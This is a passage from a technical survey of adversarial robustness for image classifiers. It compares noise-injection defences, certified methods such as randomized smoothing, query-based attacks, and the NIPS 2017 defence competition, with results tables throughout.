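where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so the noise discourages large weights. But $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 when the classifier is undecided to 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the penalty almost disappears for confident predictions. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attacker, because most of its effects cancel out.

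### What Random Self-Ensemble achieved

Liu and colleagues tested RSE with the Carlini-Wagner attack at fixed values of its constant $c$, where a higher value gives more weight to success. They assumed that the attacker knew about the randomness and adapted the attack's objective to it, using a method designed for ensembles. The results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Defence | $c = 0.01$ | $c = 0.03$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.2$ |
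|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.9% | 17.7% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Training on FGSM examples | 27.0% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Noise in training images, with capped activations | 75.1% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| RSE | 90.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% | 34.8% |

RSE's large lead is over weak defences. The FGSM training used perturbations of 0.1 to 0.3, at least three times the usual budget, and single-step training often gives no lasting robustness. Liu and colleagues also found that PGD adversarial training was slightly more robust than RSE but took about ten times as long.

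The perturbations in these tests were small. At an average $L_2$ distortion of 0.21, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on the undefended network and about 20% of the time on RSE. Random noise also easily undoes the Carlini-Wagner attack, as random resizing does.

RSE did less well under PGD. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) lists RSE at 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.1% for an adversarially trained network of a different design.

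Averaging more passes does not always help the defender. Liu and colleagues found that averaging 50 passes raised accuracy by about eight points under weaker attacks but lowered it once the average distortion exceeded 0.93. When most passes give the wrong answer, averaging them makes an error more likely than using a single pass, which may be right by chance.

### Parametric Noise Injection

RSE requires the developer to choose the noise levels by hand. Rakin and colleagues let the network learn them. Their method, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), normally adds noise to the weights. For each weight $v_i$ in a layer, it computes

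$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer. The scale $\alpha$ is a single learned number for each layer. If it is 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the typical variation among the weights. Training treats each random draw as a constant, so the gradient for the scale is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i$$

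Every noise scale starts at 0.25, and ordinary training soon drives it towards zero. The expansion used for RSE shows that random changes to the weights can only raise the training loss on average near a minimum, because the loss there curves upwards or stays flat in every direction. Training can remove this extra loss most quickly by removing the noise. In ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, all 20 scales ended below 0.01, and accuracy under PGD was 0%.

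Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the noise with adversarial training. They minimised

$$L' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(x+\delta, y)$$

where seven-step PGD finds the perturbation $\delta$ and the noise is active in both terms. Noise raises the loss on clean images but can lower it on attacked ones, so training settles on a compromise. The five earliest layers ended with scales between 0.05 and 0.77, and almost all the others stayed below 0.04.

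The noise also had to be active while PGD made the training examples. When it was off during that step, one noise scale grew to 5.9 while the others stayed close to zero. Accuracy under PGD was 18.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 71.0%.

### Separating the noise from the adversarial training

Noise can lower the loss on attacked images by making the network more robust, or simply by interfering with the attack. Rakin and colleagues measured accuracy with the noise on and off, which helps to tell these apart. The results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

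| Training | Noise at test time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNI without adversarial training | On | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training without noise | None | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial training with PNI | On | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| The same network | Off | 85.5% | 31.5% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. Adding PNI raised it by another 6.8 points, but switching off the noise in the trained network lowered it by 14.4 points, leaving the network less robust than one trained without noise. Training with PNI had therefore made the weights less robust, and the gain depended entirely on noise being present during the attack.

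Rakin and colleagues tested seven network sizes. With the noise off, six of the networks trained with PNI were less robust than those given plain adversarial training. The exception was ResNet-56, which scored 41.6% with PNI training and 40.1% with plain adversarial training. In the widest network, the gain from PNI with the noise on was only three percentage points.

A Carlini-Wagner attack on that network needed the same average $L_2$ distortion, 1.97, with or without PNI. On the larger ResNet-18, PNI raised the required distortion from 2.39 to 2.63. But these attacks took only ten gradient steps for each value of $c$, compared with up to 10,000 in Carlini and Wagner's own tests.

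Rakin and colleagues argued that noisy gradients were not the main reason for the improvement. PNI showed none of the five warning signs of masked gradients. Its accuracy levelled off after about 40 PGD steps and was still higher than that of plain adversarial training at 100 steps. None of their tests averaged gradients over the noise.

### Attacks that average over the noise

Stochastic activation pruning, an earlier defence that Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, had already shown why averaging matters. It randomly sets some of the values in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on the size of each value, and scales up the remaining values to compensate. Its designers tested it only with single gradient steps, each based on one random draw.

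Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. They also stopped gradients from exploding when the defence divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even under their stricter ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

RSE lost less accuracy, about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, when Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged ten draws per PGD step. Using more draws brought diminishing returns. They concluded that the noise obscures gradients but that averaging alone does not defeat the defence.

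PNI lost its whole advantage. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned a vision transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000. Each network came in versions with and without PNI, and all of them had adversarial training. The attack used ten PGD steps and five restarts. To average out the noise, it used 25 draws per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. With one noise scale per layer, the results were:

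| Network and budget | Clean, without and with PNI | PGD, no PNI | PGD, with PNI | PGD with averaging, with PNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 82.9% → 83.2% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.1% → 82.0% | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 71.6% → 73.5% | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 65.0% → 68.8% | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Popovic and colleagues also tried noise in the layers' outputs and separate scales for each channel or weight. In all 16 comparisons, PNI seemed to help under ordinary PGD but left the network less robust than its noise-free counterpart under PGD with averaging. Under single-step FGSM with averaging, the noisy network still looked better in seven of the 16 cases, so a developer needs both averaging and many steps to test the defence.

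PNI raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as weaker adversarial training would. The noise probably interfered with the attack used in training, so the network learned from weaker adversarial examples. The same thing happened with thermometer encoding. This interference would also explain why Rakin and colleagues' network did so badly with the noise off.

### How a noise defence passes all five signs

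The warning signs mostly detect gradients that have failed badly, whereas noise makes a gradient less accurate but still useful. In the earlier example, a single draw has the correct sign 63% of the time. Suppose PGD uses such draws to move a colour value in steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 in either direction. After a few dozen steps, the value's average position is about two thirds of the way to the limit that favours the attack. More steps do not raise this average, because the value cannot move past the limit to offset later steps in the wrong direction. Averaging 20 draws per step raises the average position to 98% of the limit.

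Accuracy that levels off as the number of steps grows is therefore not evidence against masking. The example may also explain why ordinary PGD was enough to break random resizing and padding but not PNI. An attack that uses two thirds of the perturbation budget is more than enough to fool an ordinary classifier. An adversarially trained network loses accuracy more gradually as the perturbation grows, so leaving a third of the budget unused can noticeably raise its measured accuracy.

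An attack weakened in this way shows none of the five signs. PGD still does better than FGSM because many noisy steps work better than one. Random sampling finds fewer adversarial examples than an attack that follows even a rough gradient. A larger budget still raises the attack's success rate, which reaches 100% when the budget is unlimited.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks does not help much either, because noise also disrupts query-based attacks. Dziedzic and Krishnan ran a black-box attack that starts from a misclassified image and gradually moves it towards the original. Against RSE, only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began.

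Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of signs might not cover every case of masked gradients, but Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers as examples of a trend towards treating the list as a sufficient test. They recommend adding an attack that averages gradients, though they note that this may also miss some cases. Their counterexample has a small gap, because Rakin and colleagues checked the five signs on CIFAR-10, while the averaged attacks were run on ImageNet. Still, the ImageNet results do not show the first sign, since PGD was stronger than FGSM on every network.

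### Noise layers against adversarial training

Dziedzic and Krishnan made the most direct comparison of RSE, PNI and plain adversarial training. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacked them with versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to the noise. Plain adversarial training was more robust than RSE under PGD, but RSE did better under the Carlini-Wagner attack. PNI was about level with plain adversarial training under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but slightly better at high distortions.

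They also combined RSE's fixed noise with adversarial training. The combination was more robust than adversarial training alone under both attacks, and it beat PNI in most cases. This is the best evidence in these studies that noise can add robustness to adversarial training, though it comes from one small network design. The PGD results are stronger evidence than the Carlini-Wagner results, because the Carlini-Wagner attack stops near the decision boundary, which favours noisy defences. A test with more noise draws per attack step would show how much of the gain remains.

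Rakin and colleagues found that noise in the weights worked better than noise in the values passing between layers, but Dziedzic and Krishnan found the opposite. They suggested that the values can tolerate more noise because there are about ten times as many of them as there are weights, and they vary about ten times as much. In their tests of RSE, noise in every layer worked better than noise in only the first layer or only the later ones. The shape of the noise distribution made little difference. When they tried to learn RSE's noise levels as PNI does, the levels usually became too low to be useful.

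### Later noise modules

Later methods mostly change how the noise is chosen. Learn2Perturb (2020) alternates between training the noise modules and training the network. Colored noise injection (2020) learns noise correlated across weights. CTRW (2023) draws new convolution filters from learned distributions at test time. Random projection filters (2023) replace part of the first convolutional layer with random filters.

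In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) base the noise on how attacks change a network's internal values. They run clean and attacked images through a trained network and record the differences at one layer. They compute the covariance of these differences, which describes how large they are and which ones occur together. The noise layer draws Gaussian noise with the same covariance, so the noise is strongest in the directions that attacks disturb most. They then freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images with the noise on.

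They tested a small network on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.16. The noise had the same total strength in both noisy versions:

| Attack | No noise | Equal, independent noise | Noise shaped by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| APGD | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| Square Attack | 6% | 59% | 75% |

Shaping the noise clearly helped, and noise shaped by one gradient-based attack worked about as well against the others. The method may not need adversarial examples, because noise shaped by random changes to the images gave similar protection. However, stronger noise lowered clean accuracy, and adversarial training was much more effective, keeping 74% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for shaped noise. Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over the noise, so the figures for the noisy networks may be too high. They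 present the method as a proof of concept.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines several versions of the internal values partway through a network, then runs the remaining layers once. On ResNet-50, this worked best in the second main block, and extending it to the third brought no further gain. The defence therefore repeats mostly the early layers, so it needs less computation than RSE, which averages complete passes.

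Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, propose a more elaborate module called HyCAS. It replaces each convolution with three parallel branches that limit how much a change in the input can grow. One branch removes fine detail, another uses random filters, and all three multiply their values by random masks between 0 and 1. For tests against attacks, Dhar and colleagues also use adversarial training. They report these accuracies under a 20-step version of AutoAttack at 8/255:

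| Defence | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 74.2% | 54.2% |
| Random projection filters | 82.5% | 62.6% |
| CTRW | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| HyCAS | 86.9% | 65.8% |

Dhar and colleagues attacked HyCAS without averaging over the noise. They drew one set of random values, kept it fixed while they built the adversarial example, and drew a new set for the test. They say this keeps the gradients well defined and suggests that the robustness does not come from masking. But the attacker then optimises the example against one random version of the network and tests it on another, as in the single-pattern tests of random resizing and padding.

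Another result suggests that the attacks were weak. Dhar and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network that used only noise on the image, then added the parts of HyCAS one at a time. The starting network kept 57.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues' much larger adversarially trained network kept 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The full module reached 70.1%, and the random masks accounted for 3.4 points of the increase. HyCAS also made the CIFAR-10 network about 15 times slower, at 5.14 milliseconds per image compared with 0.33. An attack that averaged gradients over many draws of the filters and masks would show how much robustness the extra computation adds.

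## What added noise can still achieve

Noise inside a network gave little protection against white-box attackers who averaged over it. It can still help prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classifier's answer, and it can disrupt attackers who can only submit images and read the results.

### PixelDP

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the first approach. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation on a database, so that changing one record barely affects the probability of any result. Their defence, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised classifier $A$ meets the condition for perturbations $\delta$ up to size $L$ if, for every set of outputs $S$,

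$$P(A(x) \in S) \le e^{\gamma}\,P(A(x+\delta) \in S) + \tau$$

Small values of $\gamma$ and $\tau$ mean that the perturbation has little effect. The condition also limits how far an attacker can move the average score $\mathbb{E}[y_i]$ of each class. The leading class $k$ is certain to stay ahead if

$$\mathbb{E}[y_k(x)] > e^{2\gamma} \max_{i \neq k} \mathbb{E}[y_i(x)] + (1+e^{\gamma})\,\tau$$

Lecuyer and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.05$. With these values, the leader needs an average score of about 56% if the runner-up's is 5%.

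A noise layer enforces the condition. With Gaussian noise, its standard deviation has to be

$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\tau)}\;\frac{\Delta L}{\gamma}$$

where $\Delta$, the sensitivity, is the most that the values entering the layer can change per unit of change in the image. With $\Delta = 1$, the noise is 2.54 times as large as $L$. Training has to keep $\Delta$ fixed, because otherwise the network can make the noise irrelevant by scaling up the values before it. Everything after the noise layer inherits the guarantee, as long as no connection bypasses the layer. One layer is therefore enough, whereas Random Self-Ensemble adds noise before every convolution and guarantees nothing.

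For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise in a small network that copies its input, and placed this network in front of Inception v3. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. Certified accuracy was 59% at an $L_2$ distance of 0.09, meaning the classifier was right on 59% of images and provably stayed right under any perturbation up to that size. However, a perturbation of that size can change one colour value by only 23 levels out of 255, or many values by much less.

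The position of the noise matters. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) added noise directly after the first layer, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers and whose sensitivity is easy to control. When they moved the noise behind the first attention block, where the network combines information from different patches, accuracy stayed at the noise-free level for every amount of noise. Training had cancelled out the noise, and there was no guarantee because sensitivity was not limited.

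PixelDP can also use Laplace noise, but with it the transformers did no better than random guessing, even at the lowest noise level. Yan and colleagues traced the failure to PixelDP's limit on the first layer's weights, which shrank the signal to about 4% of the noise. A less restrictive limit fixed the training, but the guarantee they derived for it needs about 1.47 times as much noise as the Gaussian version, so they still recommend Gaussian noise against $L_2$ attacks.

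### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added Gaussian noise directly to the image and proved a much stronger guarantee. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that an ordinary classifier $f$ chooses most often across noisy copies of the image. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the top class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

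$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the top class has a probability of at least 0.9 and the runner-up at most 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. PixelDP's condition with $\tau = 0.05$ would certify a radius of only about 0.19 for the same noise and probabilities.

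The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may cross into the other class. Cohen and colleagues considered every possible classifier that gives class A a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, and looked for the one that loses the most votes after the shift. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of votes for class A falls to

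$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and every other classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least as many. In the example, class A keeps at least 75% of the votes after a perturbation of size 0.3 and 61% after one of 0.5. The share reaches 50% at 0.64, where the majority can change.

The proof assumes nothing about the network or the attack, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result.

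### Thousands of passes per image

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use $1 - p_A$ as the upper limit for $p_B$.
4. If the limit for $p_A$ is above 50%, return the class and its radius. Otherwise return no answer.

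This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a desktop graphics card. Using fewer copies saves time but limits the radius, even when every copy gets the same label. With noise of 0.5, the largest radius the procedure can certify is:

| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

A prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies of the image and noise of 0.25, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time, though the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images. An attacker can make the classifier decline more often by altering images so that the top two classes get almost equal votes.

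The guarantee has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that this risk is too high for security-critical uses.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the passes through the network by approximating how noise affects it. They treat most of the network as linear near the image, calculate an approximate distribution for the class probabilities, and draw samples from that distribution. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. They describe the guarantees as formal, but their confidence limit covers only the sampling error within the approximation. If the real network reacts more strongly to noise than the linear version, the certified radius may be too large. Lin and colleagues report high certified accuracy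 for networks trained without noise, for which direct sampling gives poor results, so the approximation may overstate robustness.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The vote is reliable only if the classifier is accurate on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because $f$ can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

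Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They estimated the clean image directly in a single step, whereas DiffPure removes noise in many steps. The single step is faster, and classifiers were more accurate on the results. A likely reason is that each extra step adds fresh noise and leaves the model to fill in more of the picture.

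A denoiser's mistakes can still produce images unlike those the classifier knows. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore searched for noise that caused especially harmful mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet has improved as follows:

| $L_2$ radius | PixelDP | Smoothing, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | Retrained classifier, 2025 |
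|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | – | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | 29% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | – | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | – | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

Each figure uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. The largest radii need strong noise, which reduces clean accuracy. In the last column, clean accuracy is 79% for radii up to 1.5 and 68% beyond that.

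The 2025 results come from only 100 images. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images, and their method beat it by one to seven images at each radius. The overall rise since 2019 is much too large to be chance, although larger networks and more training data contributed to it.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5. The models in RobustBench's category for perturbations of the same size average 76.4% accuracy under attack, but without a guarantee. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 processor, so the 100,000 copies needed for one certificate take about two minutes.

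### When every pixel may change

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 100 colour values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8. It allows much less when the attacker changes all of them. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only against changes of up to

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0013$$

per value, or a third of one level. To cover the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, the radius would have to be about 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

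Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof using only the classifier's vote probabilities can extend the guarantee beyond the $L_2$ radius in any direction. PixelDP has the same weakness, and its networks also did poorly in practice against $L_\infty$ attacks. At a budget of 0.06, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%, compared with 22% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

### Attackers who can only send queries

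Noise can also be useful without a proof if the attacker has no access to the weights. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing outputs for slightly different images. Let $\ell(x)$ be the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival. The attacker picks a random direction $u$, takes a small step of size $\beta$ and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(x + \beta u) - \ell(x)}{\beta}\,u$$

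Averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. If the defender adds new noise to every query, the two outputs also differ because of the noise, and dividing by a small $\beta$ magnifies that error.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to CIFAR-10 images. The lead then varied between queries with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the attacker's step really changes the lead by 0.002, comparing one pair of queries gives the right direction only 51% of the time, and the attacker needs about 1,800 pairs to be right 93% of the time. The effect of a larger step would be easier to distinguish from the noise, but it would give a less accurate measure of the slope. A white-box attacker does not have this problem, because one backward pass gives the exact gradient for each noisy copy.

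Other attacks use only the predicted label. They query images close to the boundary between two classes and check which side each one falls on. Added noise often pushes these images across the boundary. It changed the label for about a quarter of the attackers' queries but only 2.1% of ordinary images.

Byun and colleagues compared their method with other randomised defences, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an $L_2$ budget of 1.0 and four attacks that see only labels. The attack columns give success rates after 10,000 queries:

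| Defence | Clean accuracy | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| Small input noise | 90.6% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 12.4% |
| Random Self-Ensemble | 83.4% | 19.8% | 18.7% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| Parametric Noise Injection | 85.2% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 20.6% | 20.4% |

Small input noise gave similar protection while reducing clean accuracy much less, and it needs no retraining. On ImageNet, six attacks with 20,000 queries succeeded 87.9% of the time on average without a defence, 22.5% with random resizing and padding, and 10.0% with small input noise. Too little noise is less reliable. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 81.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

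### The price of averaging queries

An attacker can send each image several times and use the most common label. Byun and colleagues tested this with HopSkipJump against noise of 0.01:

| Total queries per image | Each image sent once | Each image sent repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 times) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 times) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 times) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 times) |

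The conclusion that averaging is inefficient holds for small numbers of queries, but with 200,000 queries averaging raised the success rate by half. The same attack fooled the undefended network on 86.4% of images with only 2,000 queries, so the noise made the attacker use 100 times as many queries for about half the success. The extra queries matter if the defender charges for them or looks for long series of similar images. Averaging does not help every attack, and GeoDA's success rate stayed at 12.2% with ten repeats.

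Attackers can avoid much of this extra effort if they have a similar model of their own. The Subspace Attack uses gradients from substitute networks to choose which directions to test. It succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries despite the noise.

### Changing the scores instead of the image

Some defences falsify the scores that the attacker sees and leave the image unchanged. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, makes the correct class's lead appear to grow when it is shrinking. *Dashed Line Defense* shows that an attacker can beat AAA by reversing direction whenever progress stops.

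The paper's own defence changes the reported lead but never the predicted label. It divides the true lead into intervals and reports it through two interleaved rules. As the true lead falls, the reported lead falls under one rule and rises under the other. With the paper's settings, a true lead of 4.0 appears as 0.60, 3.9 as 4.53 and 3.8 as 0.66, so an attacker who has reached 4.0 would reject both improvements.

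The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, 2,500 queries and Square Attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The attack came in four versions, including one that reverses direction and one that sometimes accepts an apparently worse image. The lowest accuracy under any version was:

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
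| AAA, original version | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA, revised version | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

The last row probably overstates the protection. The version of the attack that worked best against Dashed Line Defense sometimes accepts worse images, and it is weak in general. It left even the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, barely less than the defended one. An attack that handled the false scores without losing so much strength could do better.

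An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the labels. The defence has no effect on such attacks, according to the paper. In Byun and colleagues' tests, a label-only attack called HopSkipJump fooled an undefended ImageNet network on 99.6% of images within 20,000 queries, at an $L_2$ budget of 5.0.

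## Whether defences at different stages add up

A developer can combine several of these defences, for example by compressing each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. One argument for combining them is that they work in different ways. Räber and colleagues write that purifying the image "should work independently" of any robustness in the classifier. If two defences each stopped half of all attacks and failed independently, only a quarter of attacks would get through both. But an attacker who knows about both will look for a perturbation that beats them together, so their failures will no longer be independent.

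### The NIPS 2017 competition

The best-known evidence for combining defences comes from a competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the rules. Teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks as finished programs. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished photographs, with a random budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16/255 for each batch of 100, and then ran every defence on the results. A defence $d$ scored its average accuracy over all attacks $a$ in the set $A$ and all $N$ images:

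$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(x_k)) = y_k\right]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Attacks that crashed or ran out of time did not count, and the published scores imply that 145 remained. After the competition, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
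|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HGD, a trained denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, adversarially trained network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter, several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Entry with the best worst-case result | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Adversarially trained network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The entries in second and 56th place used the same network, so random resizing and padding seemed to add 15 points. Xie and colleagues had combined the two because they expected adversarial training to stop single-step attacks and randomisation to stop iterative ones. Their own tests on Inception ResNet v2 fit this idea:

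| Defence | FGSM, 10/255 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.2% | 0.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Both | 87.9% | 86.1% |

In the last two rows, the attacker knew about the randomisation but prepared for only 21 fixed patterns. The fourth-placed entrant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, also found that the parts depended on each other. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, made little difference to ordinary networks but helped adversarially trained ones.

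### Why the competition says little about white-box security

The attackers could not see or query the defences, or revise an attack after a defence was final, so the competition measured how well their attack programs transferred to unknown classifiers.

The adversarially trained network was an exception because its weights were public. The winning attack and the runner-up, by Sangxia Huang, both used them. At 16/255, Huang's attack fooled that network on 87.4% of images, compared with 58.1% and 62.8% for two adversarially trained networks that Huang had held back for testing. The network in 56th place therefore faced attacks built partly on its own weights, while the version with random resizing and padding faced attacks that did not take its extra layers into account. Xie and colleagues also averaged predictions over 30 random patterns and flipped some of the images, which may explain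 part of the 15 points.

The scoring rule also favoured defences that did well against weak attacks, because it counted every attack equally, whereas a real attacker would choose the strongest. Against the strongest attack, the winner kept 11.8% accuracy, and an attacker who could pick the best attack for each image would reduce accuracy to that level or lower.

Later white-box tests confirmed the problem. HGD learns to make the classifier respond to a cleaned image as it would to the original, so that leftover noise does not grow from layer to layer. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that it improved robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, but *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) found that it did not withstand white-box attacks. An EOT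 attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network with random resizing and padding to 0%. *CAAD 2018* (2018) still counts the competition as evidence that both defences resisted the transfer attacks of the time, which seems fair.

### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one when the attacker knows about all of them. They measured the average $L_2$ change an attack needed.

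Their first example was feature squeezing, which classifies three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed by a median filter. If the predictions differ too much, the system flags the image as adversarial. Reducing the colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. The attack succeeded on every image in these tests:

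| Defence | Change needed, MNIST | Change needed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with detection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Beating the combination on MNIST required a change 23% larger than beating its stronger part alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed easier to beat than colour reduction alone. This is unlikely, because an image that gets past the detector should usually fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is probably too high, because the attack had no gradient through the rounding step and relied on finding a successful image by chance.

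He and colleagues then combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. The system rejected an image if any detector objected. To attack all three at once, they turned the classifier and detectors into one network with an extra class for rejected images. With classifier logits $F_i$ and detector outputs $D_j$, which are positive when a detector objects, the extra logit is

$$G_{\text{reject}}(x) = \left(\max_j D_j(x) + 1\right)\max_i F_i(x)$$

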